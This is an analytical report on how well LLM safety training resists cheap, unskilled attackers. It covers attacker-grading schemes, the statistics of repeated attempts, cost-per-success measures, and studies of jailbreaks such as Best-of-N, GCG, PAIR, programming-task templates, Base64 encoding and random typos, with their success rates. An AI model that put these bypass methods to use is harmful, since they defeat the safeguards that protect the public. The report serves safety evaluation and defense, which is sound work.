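# How well LLM safety training withstands unskilled, low-cost attackers

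## Who the low-cost attacker is

Safety training is the part of a language model's training that teaches it to refuse or deflect harmful requests. Developers add it before release because a model trained on a very large body of text can write about almost anything, including subjects they would rather it didn't help with. Some users then try to get around safety training. A few are experts whom developers recruit to do this. Others have an ordinary account, some tricks copied from the internet, and little money, time or skill. How well safety training withstands this second group is a separate question from how well it withstands experts.

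*Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes the usual methods of safety training. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good behaviour, including refusals, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers turn those preferences into a score and train the model to increase it. In a newer variant, another AI system does much of the comparing, using a written set of principles. Most developers combine these methods.

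Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but it does not remove what the model learned earlier. The Frontier Model Forum says it changes "surface-level behaviors without altering underlying model capabilities". An attacker who can retrain the model can therefore remove the refusals, sometimes with only a few dozen harmful examples. Attackers who can only send it messages can look for a wording that the training did not cover.

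A jailbreak is a way of prompting that makes a model comply with a request its safeguards should block. Common methods include rephrasing the request, splitting it into smaller steps and hiding it in some other context. Developers can patch the jailbreaks they learn about, but patching too aggressively makes the model refuse legitimate requests, such as ordinary medical questions.

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most of the harmful requests in a domain. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", so counts of universal jailbreaks from different studies shouldn't be compared without checking the thresholds. Universal jailbreaks matter because a harmful project usually needs many answers, and an ordinary jailbreak may yield only one. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can also write it down and pass it on.

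### What else stands in the way

Safety training is one of several safeguards, which are all the measures between a user and harmful output. In a hosted service, where the model runs on the company's computers, separate programs called classifiers check the model's input and output and can stop an answer partway through. Some classifiers are language models with a short instruction to look for harmful content, and others are models that developers train for this one job. Probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, cost even less to run. The company can also end a session, send a conversation to a human reviewer, close an account or, in severe cases, call the police.

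These layers vary a lot in strength. The Frontier Model Forum says Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which learn from an explicit list of permitted and restricted content, resisted universal jailbreaks through thousands of hours of human testing. It also warns that simpler prompted classifiers tend to miss requests split into innocent-looking pieces or spread over several accounts.

Almost all of this disappears when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download the open-weight model and run it at home. Businesses that build on such models can add classifiers, but an attacker has no reason to. Nobody monitors the attacker or can close their account, so safety training is the only remaining defense.

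### What "low-cost" measures

A low-cost attacker is someone with ordinary access, public techniques or tools, and little money, time or skill with language models. That definition bundles together quantities that can move independently:

- Access: a chat window, an API (a channel through which a program can send requests automatically), or the downloaded weights.
- Money, for subscriptions, API fees or rented hardware.
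- Hours of the person's own time.
- The number of attempts. A script can send thousands of requests while its owner sleeps, so hours are a poor guide to this.
- LLM skill, meaning skill at getting a model to comply.
- Domain skill, meaning knowledge of the harmful task itself.
- Tools, such as published collections of jailbreaks or programs that apply them.

People most often confuse expertise in a subject with skill at jailbreaking. For example, a trained chemist who first used a chatbot last week and a practised jailbreaker who gave up chemistry at school might both want help with the same dangerous synthesis.

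If the chemist asks outright and the model refuses, the chemist rewords the question once or twice and may well give up. In that case safety training has worked. But the chemist also knows which parts of the problem are hard and can ask about them one at a time, in terms any student might use. Such questions may never trigger a refusal. The chemist also has a fair chance of noticing the model's mistakes.

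The jailbreaker bypasses the refusal in an afternoon and gets several pages of confident-sounding instructions. The jailbreaker cannot tell whether the instructions are correct or what they leave out, and would not know what to ask when the first step failed.

A study that classed both people as "non-experts" would average two quite different failures. A claim that a model "resists novices" has the same problem unless it specifies what the novices are new to.

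LLM skill is also easier to borrow than domain skill. A jailbreak is usually a piece of text that the chemist can copy from a forum without understanding why it works, but laboratory experience can't be copied this way. Finding a working jailbreak may take effort, but reusing a known one can take almost none. Software can substitute for LLM skill too. In some experiments, a script makes random changes to a request and resubmits it until a version gets through. A lack of LLM skill is therefore a weaker barrier than it looks, at least where a working jailbreak is circulating. A lack of domain skill is harder to make up for, except to the extent that the model itself provides what is missing, which is the main concern.

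### Grading attackers by effort: the Common Criteria

Security engineers had to specify which attackers a product should withstand long before language models existed. Evaluators using the Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, calculate the "attack potential" an attack requires from five factors: time, specialist expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (how much access the attack needs, and at what risk of detection) and equipment. One factor can partly substitute for another, so expertise or better equipment may save time.

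Each factor earns points. A slide deck for evaluators, GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), gives the ranges for four of them. Time runs from 1 point for under a week to 19 for more than six months, expertise from 0 for a layman to 8 for several experts in different fields, knowledge of the product from 0 to 11, and window of opportunity from 0 to 10. With everything else equal, an attack that takes a layman seven months scores 19 on time and expertise together, and an attack that several experts finish within days scores 9. The scale therefore treats patience as scarcer than expertise. That seems wrong for a language model, where a cheap script can replace much of the patience. According to the Common Criteria, the values in their example tables have no mathematical proof and may need adjusting for each technology.

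The form of the final claim does transfer well. The evaluator states which level of attacker the product resists, on a scale of Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate and High. A product that resists a Basic attacker may still have weaknesses, provided that only an Enhanced-Basic or stronger attacker could exploit them. At the lowest level, the evaluator looks for weaknesses just by searching public sources. The equivalent for a language model would be to try jailbreaks already on the internet, which is roughly where a low-cost attacker would start.

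Factor by factor, the fit is uneven:

| Factor | Levels or meaning in the Common Criteria | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a day to more than six months | Carries over, but needs a count of attempts beside it |
| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert, multiple experts | Splits into LLM skill and domain skill |
| Knowledge of the target | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical | Separates low-cost attackers poorly: they all have public knowledge, which can include working jailbreaks |
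| Window of opportunity | Amount of access and risk of detection | Usage limits, monitoring and bans on a hosted service; no limit at all on downloaded weights |
| Equipment | Hardware and software the attack requires | An ordinary computer for prompting; rented processors for retraining |

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), a guide for people who evaluate products such as bank cards, scores the work of identifying an attack separately from the work of exploiting it, taking into account that a script may be published on the internet. It then adds the two scores, because both phases together make up the complete attack. That may be reasonable for smartcards, but it would badly overstate the protection against jailbreaks, because someone who copies a jailbreak only has to do the work of exploiting it, and someone else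 has already done the work of identifying it.

Two things that matter for language models have no separate factor. The first is that a model's answers vary between attempts, so a request may fail nine times and work on the tenth. The second is that an attack can partly succeed. An evaluator makes a yes-or-no judgment about whether an attacker can violate a product's security requirements. But a jailbroken model may comply fully and still give a wrong or useless answer, and whether that answer does any harm depends on the reader's domain skill.

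### Grading attackers by effort: RAND's operational capacities

The second scale comes from AI security. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, defines five "operational capacity" categories in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to prevent model theft that drew on interviews with 32 experts. The lowest category, OC1 or "amateur attempts", covers operations roughly comparable to, or less capable than, one person with limited professional expertise in information security who spends several days and up to $1,000. OC2 is one broadly capable person with several weeks, up to $10,000 and some cyber infrastructure of their own. The highest, OC5, is a thousand people with up to $1 billion and the backing of a leading state.

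RAND later reused the same five categories for protecting the technical know-how behind AI systems. Defining an attacker by budget, days and headcount lets outsiders dispute the definition, and people making safety claims about language models could define attackers the same way. The five categories themselves transfer less well to those claims, for two reasons.

One is resolution. A hobbyist hacker with $1,000 to spend belongs in OC1, and so does a teenager with a free chat account, since the definition has a ceiling and no floor. Nearly everyone whom this subject concerns lands in the bottom box. When the thing to protect is a file of weights on a guarded server, nothing is lost by lumping them together. With jailbreaks, the difference between ten attempts by hand and a thousand dollars' worth of automated ones may decide the outcome. (The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is a more recent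 attempt at grading made for jailbreaks in particular.)

The other limit on borrowing RAND's scale is that it is a single ranking, in which each category by definition includes all the capacities of those below it. The chemist and the jailbreaker cannot both be placed on such a scale, because each can do something the other cannot. This is not a flaw in RAND's study, which openly presents the single scale as a simplification and leaves the misuse of ordinary API access outside its scope.

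One of RAND's side remarks may apply to LLM jailbreaks better than its scale does. States with large hacking programmes build an attack once and use it many times, so each further use costs far less than developing the attack. RAND gives this as a reason to fear attackers at the top of its scale. People at the bottom can make the same saving by using published jailbreaks.

### Whom developers say they guard against

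The large developers each publish a frontier safety framework, a document that states which capabilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects its members' thresholds for cyberattacks as of January 2026. Some of these thresholds specify the kind of attacker they concern.

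Amazon's threshold covers help to "a moderately skilled actor", which it describes as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. Microsoft's medium risk level applies to a model that helps "a low-skilled actor" with low-level phishing and similar work, and its high level to one that gives "a low-to-medium skilled actor" meaningful help with highly disruptive attacks. Its critical level covers both enabling a low-skilled actor to find and exploit major vulnerabilities and giving "a well-resourced and expert actor" new strategies against hardened targets. The entries for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI describe what the model could do or what damage would follow, without specifying the human attacker.

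The Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus forming around "non-expert uplift", where uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. By its reading, most of the frameworks focus on models lowering the barrier for low-skilled people, and they generally contain little about the most capable state-backed groups. The Forum also admits that words like "significant" and "meaningful", which several thresholds use to describe uplift, have no settled meaning.

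Skill in these definitions always means domain skill. Amazon's undergraduate has studied hacking, but the threshold doesn't specify whether this person can talk a model out of a refusal. Microsoft's definition would count a jailbreaker who knows no chemistry as low-skilled, but not a chemist who has never jailbroken a model. None of the definitions includes a sum of money, a number of hours or a number of attempts. A capability threshold doesn't much need these figures, because its purpose is to settle when safeguards become necessary. Without them, though, the term "low-skilled actor" doesn't establish how much effort the safeguards must withstand.

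### Does helping the unskilled matter?

Two intuitions pull in opposite directions here, and each is respectable.

On the first view, unskilled people can do little harm even with help. Serious harm takes materials, equipment, practice and persistence through repeated failures, and written instructions supply none of these. Someone who can't spot an error in the instructions will probably fail because of one. People driven enough to acquire the missing skills don't stay unskilled for long. The Common Criteria make the general point that a highly motivated attacker is likely to acquire the expertise the job needs. If this is right, a jailbreak by a novice is mostly an embarrassment for the developer, and expert attackers deserve the attention.

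A model's help matters most to unskilled people. An answer that saves an expert some research time may give a novice something otherwise out of reach. There are also far more novices than experts, and the Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to count uplift that is small for each novice attacker but spread over a whole population of them.

The two intuitions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. Suppose a harmful task has ten steps, of which a novice can manage two alone and an expert nine. With a model's help, the novice manages six and the expert all ten. The model adds four steps for the novice and only one for the expert, which fits the second intuition, but only the expert finishes the task, which fits the first. If the model's help let the novice manage all ten steps, the first intuition would be wrong. The main question is therefore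 how much of the task the model can do, which depends on the task and the year.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* tested publicly available AI agents on "capture the flag" challenges, which are practice puzzles in breaking into systems. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with plain prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. Both novices and fairly technical users had failed some of these challenges with help from a 2025 chatbot. Although those earlier failures fit the first intuition, the agents' success counts against it, at least for work that a person can do entirely at a keyboard.

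How strongly the result counts against it is less clear. Practice puzzles specify exactly what the agent should look for, and RAND points out that testing only attacks leaves out whatever AI does for defenders. A legitimate training exercise is also a weak test of refusals, so the result is evidence about domain skill more than about safety training. None of this carries over to chemistry, where someone still has to do the work by hand.

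Giving real people the same task with and without a model would provide better evidence. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) reports such a trial on offensive hacking, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. The stated reason for the study was a significant gap in knowledge about how the risk is distributed among attackers, especially those below expert level.

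## The arithmetic of repeated attempts and attack budgets

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an attacker with no skill can just ask again. Basic probability is enough to calculate how much this helps and to explain how a model can pass a careful test and then fail in public.

Suppose that one attempt at a harmful request succeeds with probability p, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. Suppose too that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^k. The attacker needs only one success, so the probability of success within k attempts is

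1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a 9.6% chance, a hundred give 63%, and five hundred give 99.3%.

Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), but they use the term for both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of harmful requests on which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success and the tester tried every request a hundred times, the same model would have an ASR of about 1% by the first definition and about 63% by the second.

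### What a test with no successes can rule out

Now suppose p is 0.1% and a tester makes 500 attempts. The chance that all of them fail is 0.999^500, or about 61%, so the tester will more often than not report that the model resisted every attempt.

After 500 straight failures, the tester can still put an upper bound on p. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which 500 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^500 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.6%, and dividing three by the number of attempts gives about the same result. If p is 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

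Then the developer releases the model, and 1,000 people make 20 attempts each. Each person's chance of success is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%, so about 20 people succeed. If p were at the upper bound, about 113 would. The clean test is consistent with both outcomes. Nobody did anything harder than try 20 times, but together they made 20,000 attempts, forty times as many as the tester.

### When attempts depend on one another

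These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which real attempts often are not. At a model's least random setting, an identical request tends to get an identical answer, so resending it achieves little. If the tester's 500 attempts were 50 wordings sent ten times each, and each wording always got the same answer, the test would provide only as much information as 50 attempts. The upper bound on p would then be 5.8% instead of 0.6%.

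If each person's 20 attempts resemble one another, they count as fewer than 20 independent attempts, and fewer people succeed than the formula predicts. Correlation between people doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it does change the spread around that number. If all 1,000 people copy the same forum post, there might be a 2% chance that everyone succeeds and a 98% chance that nobody does. The expected number is still 20, as it would be if people succeeded independently, but few developers would consider the two situations equally bad.

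An attempt can also affect the chance that later ones succeed. Someone who revises the request after reading each refusal may raise p, while a hosted service that closes the account after the fifth attempt cuts p to zero. The formula for independent attempts is therefore a baseline, and the actual probability of success can be higher or lower.

### Why the last requests take so long

The formula applies to a single request, but a benchmark averages over many, and some are much harder to get past a model than others, which changes the shape of the curve. Suppose a third of the requests in a test have p = 10%, a third 1% and a third 0.1%, so that the average is 3.7%. The table gives the share of these requests that still have no success after a given number of attempts, and the same share for a test in which every request has p = 3.7%.

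| Attempts per request | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Average of the three groups | Every request at 3.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% | 69% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 42% | 2% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | under 0.01% | 37% | 12% | practically 0 |

Within each group, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate falls far more slowly because attacks on the easy requests succeed early, leaving the hard ones.

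*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows when this produces a power law, in which the failure rate is proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining failures by the same factor. The average failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over the distribution of p. When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to zero unless p is below roughly 1/k, so the requests that still fail are mostly those with p that small. How fast the average falls therefore depends on how many requests have a p very close to zero. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average would be exactly 1/(k + 1). More generally, the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), and under mild conditions only then.

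The evidence on jailbreaks came from Best-of-N jailbreaking, an attack that resubmits randomly altered versions of a request until one works. The data covered several models and 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail fell exponentially as the number of attempts grew. Averaged over requests, it followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, where it fell faster than any power law. The attack succeeded against that model on every request within the permitted number of attempts, so no very hard requests slowed the average decline.

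A benchmark curve therefore does not describe an individual attacker's prospects very well. Someone who wants one particular answer faces a single, unknown p, and each failure is evidence that the request is hard. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance that the next attempt works after k failures is 1/(k + 2), or about 1% after a hundred failures. A sensible attacker would switch techniques long before then, while a script would keep trying.

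The power law makes it possible to predict the results of large attacks from small ones. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assumed that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The failure rate after N attempts is then approximately a constant times N^(−α), where α is larger when fewer requests have p near 0. They estimated α from a small number of attempts per request and used it to extrapolate from the observed failure rate. For example, suppose 60% of requests have yielded after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. By the thousandth attempt, the remaining 40% shrinks by a factor of 10^0.3, or about two, so the predicted success rate is 80%. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000, their predictions missed by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract (the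 introduction has 1.25), against 12.04 for a naive baseline.

Feng and colleagues point out that the fitted numbers apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests. The judge, which is the person or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful compliance, is a particular concern because its mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, as the model's do. If a judge wrongly marks one refusal in a thousand as harmful, then after 1,000 attempts at each request it will have recorded a success on about 63% of requests, even if the model never complied.

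### Wordings that nobody tested

So far every attempt at a request has had the same p, but ordinary users each write their own wording, and some wordings work much better than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the p of a particular wording its elicitation probability. If each of n wordings is sent once, the chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the product of all the (1 − p)s, which is the earlier formula with a different p in each factor.

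A small test can miss nearly all of the risk in this setting. If one of 100,000 wordings works half the time and the rest never work, a tester who samples 1,000 of them has a 1% chance of including the one that works. If users send all 100,000 after release, someone will send that wording, and once it succeeds, other people can copy it.

Jones and colleagues try to predict how effective the best untested wording will be from the most effective wordings in a test. They convert each wording's probability p of eliciting harmful content to a score, −log(−log p), because theory suggests that the highest scores then rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of wordings. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. To check the method, they had a model generate 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely two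 Claude models, with and without safety training, were to reply with certain harmful content.

When the risk at 90,000 requests was forecast from a test of 900, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is loose by most standards, but simply counting successes in the test might have given zero. The forecasts for the single best wording were too low about a third of the time, and they depend heavily on which ten requests happened to score highest. Most of the measurements were of the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't the same as the probability of a useful set of instructions. The method also assumes that attackers don't adapt and that the test requests resemble those the public will send. These assumptions seem reasonable for novices who each try something of their own, but poor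 if the novices have all read the same forum.

### The cost of a success

A probability of success doesn't settle whether an attack is worth anyone's while, which also depends on what it costs. The simplest measure is the average cost per success:

cost per success = mean budget per request ÷ ASR

ASR here means the share of requests that succeed within the budget. Attacking N requests uses N times the mean budget and produces N times the ASR in successes, so the budget used per success is the mean budget divided by the ASR.

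If an attacker makes ten attempts per request at $0.004 each and succeeds on 20% of requests, the budget is $0.04 per request and each success costs $0.20. If a person spends two minutes typing each attempt and reading the reply, and that time is valued at $20 an hour, the budget rises to about $6.71 per request and the cost per success to about $33.50. Nearly all of that is labour, so a fall in API prices would make almost no difference, but a script that did the typing and reading would cut the cost by more than 99%. The hourly rate is also debatable, since a teenager with a free evening may not count the time as a cost.

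*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to evaluate a defense. The defense trains a small model to reason about where a whole conversation is heading before it answers, since many attackers split a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Across seven such attacks, average ASR fell from 74.9% to 14.5% of requests. The defense multiplied the attacker's cost per success by 3.1 for one attack and by 122 for another.

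The figure of 122 is uncertain because it rests on only two successes in 120 requests (an ASR of 1.7%). An earlier version of the same defense let through three and scored 83. When the ASR is this small, a single success changes the result substantially. With no successes, the effort per success would be infinite, which a test of 120 requests could not justify. The unit of effort also differs between the seven attacks. For some it is turns of conversation and for others whole attempts or rounds of search, so the multipliers for different attacks aren't directly comparable.

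The average number of attempts per success also depends on when the attacker gives up. If every request had the same p and attempts were independent, the average would be 1/p wherever the attacker stopped. With the mixture of easy and hard requests in the table above, an attacker who stops at the first success or after ten attempts makes about 34 attempts per success. Raising the limit to 100 attempts increases the average to 98, and raising it to 1,000 increases it to 282, because the extra attempts all go into hard requests. A low average is therefore no reassurance about the easy requests, and an attacker who needs the answer to one particular hard question may badly underestimate the attempts required by relying on it.

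### Paying once for a jailbreak

A larger gap in the formula is that it assumes every attacker starts from nothing. Discovery cost is the cost of finding a working jailbreak, and reuse cost is the cost of applying a known one. Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes 100 hours, worth $2,000 at the same hourly rate, and that pasting it into a chat window takes two minutes and works half the time. The discoverer's first success costs just over $2,000. Everyone who copies the jailbreak pays about $1.33 per success in labour and a fraction of a cent in fees.

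As with the smartcard scores, adding the two costs would overstate how hard it is to copy an existing attack. Whoever discovered the attack has already covered the cost of finding it, often for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as publishing a paper.

Published jailbreaks don't always come with code that a novice could run, so copying one used to take some work. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents read a paper about a jailbreak, write a program that carries it out, and check the program against the paper. They applied it to 30 published attacks, eight of which had no official code. The agents took 28.2 minutes on average to produce a working program, and no human wrote any of the code. The average reproduced success rate was within 0.3 percentage points of the published average, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled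 out. Individual rates were off by 5.7 points on average, and one was 20 points too high.

The 28 minutes don't include the time Fang and colleagues spent building the system, including a shared code library designed to help keep benchmarks up to date. A novice with a general coding assistant might take longer or fail. Still, it now looks as if a person can delegate the last technical step between reading about an attack and running it.

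Publication also helps defenders, because developers read the same papers and can patch a hosted model so that the attack no longer works. They cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a published jailbreak can stay useful against those copies for much longer.

### What to count

Cost per success needs a unit, and the choice can change which attack looks cheap.

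| Unit | What it counts | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Tries at a request | One try may be a single message or a long conversation |
| Target calls | Answers generated by the model under attack | Work by other models, length of the text, and the labour of writing a template |
| Tokens | Word fragments read and written | Which model processed them, and at what price |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic operations by the models involved | Human labour, usage limits and bans; outsiders can't measure them for closed models |
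| Dollars | Fees and hardware, plus labour if somebody prices it | Free or stolen access, and how fast prices change |
| Hours | Elapsed or working time | Whose hours they are, and how many attempts ran in parallel |

The AI Security Leaderboard states its costs in dollars, which are probably the easiest unit for an outsider to interpret but go out of date fastest. Hours are closest to the real constraint for a person typing by hand, while someone running a script cares more about how many calls the service will allow before it closes the account. No rate for converting hours to calls holds for everyone, so a single total would hide which limit actually stops a given attacker.

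### Equal numbers of target calls

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) argues for measuring attack budgets mainly in calls to the target model, because every attack on a hosted model must make them and anyone can count them. Services also limit these calls, and repeated harmful requests may get an account suspended. Earlier papers had mostly tested each attack with whatever budget its inventors had chosen. The researchers reran 11 attacks with the same maximum, usually 100 target calls per request, and stopped at the first success. Each refusal counted as a call, as did each answer in a batch. They used 200 HarmBench requests, five target models and one automated judge, and separately counted calls to any helper model that an attack used to write prompts.

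The ranking of the attacks depended on the budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP, which uses a helper model to write and prune a branching set of prompts, had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. After 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Feng and colleagues found a similar crossing on GPT-4.1-mini, where random alterations of the text started behind a trained attack but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. Reporting ASR at only one budget can therefore make either kind of attack look better, depending on the budget chosen.

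Simple methods did well throughout. A set of eight fixed templates that disguise requests as programming tasks succeeded on an average of 90.7% of requests across the five targets, with at most eight calls per request. Best-of-N averaged 81.3% and used no helper model. Only one of the seven more elaborate methods, ReNeLLM, did better than either, with 98.7% and an average of 3.9 target calls. It needed so few partly because a helper model rewrote each prompt several times before anything was sent to the target, and a count of target calls doesn't include that work.

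Success rates were lower in a second experiment on newer models, which used 100 requests from another public set, a maximum of 20 calls and a stricter judge. The programming templates succeeded on 33% of requests to GPT-5 and 11% each to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Best-of-N succeeded on 7%, 2% and 12%, respectively. Part of the drop must come from the smaller budget and stricter judge, so the two experiments can't show how much the models improved. Neither experiment supports applying the 90.7% rate to recent closed models.

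He and colleagues then combined several cheap tricks into a new attack, in which a small open-weight model rewords the request once per attempt. Within 20 calls, it succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5, 80% to Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tricks were already public, and the researchers released their code. On these figures, a low-cost attacker's chances depended much more on having the latest published method than on a larger budget.

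He and colleagues acknowledge that counting target calls leaves out token counts, prices and the labour of devising templates. Leaving out that labour is harmless when assessing an attacker who only copies templates, but it would be a serious omission for a developer who wanted to know how soon the next template will appear.

### Counting computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, took the opposite approach and measured the effort of an attack in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations. Cryptographers have long rated a system by its work factor, the computation needed to break it, and the researchers wanted an equivalent for jailbreaks. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so an attack's computation can be estimated from the sizes of the models involved and the length of the text.

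They compared three attacks of up to ten steps each. GCG, which takes the most computation, needs the model's weights. It uses gradients, which show how small changes in the input would affect the output, to build a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply, and it tests 128 candidate strings at every step. In PAIR, a helper model rewrites the request after each refusal. The third attack, which takes the least computation, picks at random from eight well-known kinds of template.

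In the Qwen2.5 family of open-weight models, GCG needed 20 times as much computation to succeed on half the requests against the 7-billion-parameter model as against the 0.5-billion-parameter one. Templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Within ten steps, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests against the smaller model and 73% against the larger, while templates succeeded on 99% and 94%.

The success rates are better evidence of resistance than the factors of 20 and 2.8. The larger Qwen model has about 15 times as many parameters, so GCG would need about 15 times as much computation even if it took the same number of steps. Most of the twentyfold rise therefore comes from running a bigger model. The formula for templates also includes the judge's computation, which doesn't grow with the target model and so lowers the ratio. An attacker using a hosted service pays a fee set by the company rather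 than the cost of the computation, and someone who reads the replies needs no judge. The success rates avoid these complications and support the same conclusion, that within this family extra size helped somewhat against gradient attacks and hardly at all against low-compute templates.

Some kinds of further training made templates more effective. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested successive versions of Tulu 3, an open-weight model released at each stage of training. Templates succeeded on 50% of requests within ten steps after supervised fine-tuning, 67% after preference training, and 90% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. They also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Success fell from 86% to 83% with templates and from 98% to 75% with PAIR, but rose from 36% to 67% with GCG. The cost of breaking the safety-trained version also varied about fivefold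 by subject, with cybercrime among the cheapest.

Attackers who lack the target's weights can sometimes run GCG on another model and use the resulting string against the target. In one study, strings built on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded on 15% of requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, and more computation helped little. The researchers used only models with at most 8 billion parameters and did not test larger budgets or closed models.

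Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) had already reported the FLOPs each attack used alongside its success rate in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, which first circulated in 2024. They objected that existing comparisons put fluent requests side by side with strings of gibberish, which a simple filter could catch. They counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and used these counts to compute perplexity, a measure of how improbable a passage is. An attack was successful only if the perplexity of every eight-token stretch stayed below a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass.

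The filter stopped the unmodified versions of the two attacks that produce gibberish. The researchers then rewrote both attacks to choose only strings the filter would accept. Averaged over ten open-weight models, the stronger attack, a random search over an added string, succeeded on 82% of requests, compared with 89% without the filter. The other, GCG, succeeded on 24%, compared with 28%. Attacks designed to read naturally lost little or nothing, but most had done poorly even without the filter. Someone able to change a few lines of the original code would therefore have succeeded almost as often as without the filter. It protected against the least skilled attackers, who could only copy that code, until somebody published the modified version.

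## Experiments with simple automated attacks

The cheapest attacks described so far change a request's wording or presentation but keep its meaning. Researchers still use two ideas from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) to explain why these attacks work.

### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei and colleagues used the term "competing objectives" for conflicts between the aims a model is trained on. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can word a request so that refusing conflicts with the other two aims. In one such attack, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and text that begins with agreement rarely turns into a refusal. When the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting,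 the attack stopped working on GPT-4.

The other idea is mismatched generalisation. A model's early training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training does, so it may be able to follow requests in an unusual encoding, language or format without having been trained to refuse harmful ones in that form. GPT-4, for example, answered harmful requests written in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits.

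The researchers used both ideas to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They tested 32 requests based on the developers' red-teaming and 317 that GPT-4 generated. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on more than 96% of the requests overall. These models are long out of date, but the explanation has held up.

Similar evidence exists for the filters used alongside a model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available filter models. The most accurate one correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as research or business tasks, so they may simply have been harder. Another filter's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points, so a large drop isn't inevitable.

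After an attack succeeds, almost any jailbreak fits one of the two ideas, but neither predicts how often a particular disguise will work, so researchers have to measure that with experiments.

### Random typing errors

In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), Vega, Huang and colleagues tested one of the least skilled attacks a script can carry out. The script made 25 copies of a harmful request, changed each at random and sent them all, without using the replies to improve later attempts. In some runs it replaced, inserted or deleted 5% of the characters. In others it added a random string, about 5% as long as the request, at the beginning, middle or end. They tested the attack on 17 models with 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public set that covers 45 kinds of harmful request, and used a small model trained for the purpose to check whether each answer complied.

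The attack raised the share of successful requests by up to about 11 to 21 percentage points on Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2, which had all had explicit safety training. Errors scattered through the request worked better than inserted strings, sometimes at least twice as well. Vega and colleagues suggest that scattered errors do more to change how the model divides text into tokens. The resulting request is still readable but unlike anything in the safety training, which would make the attack's success a case of mismatched generalisation.

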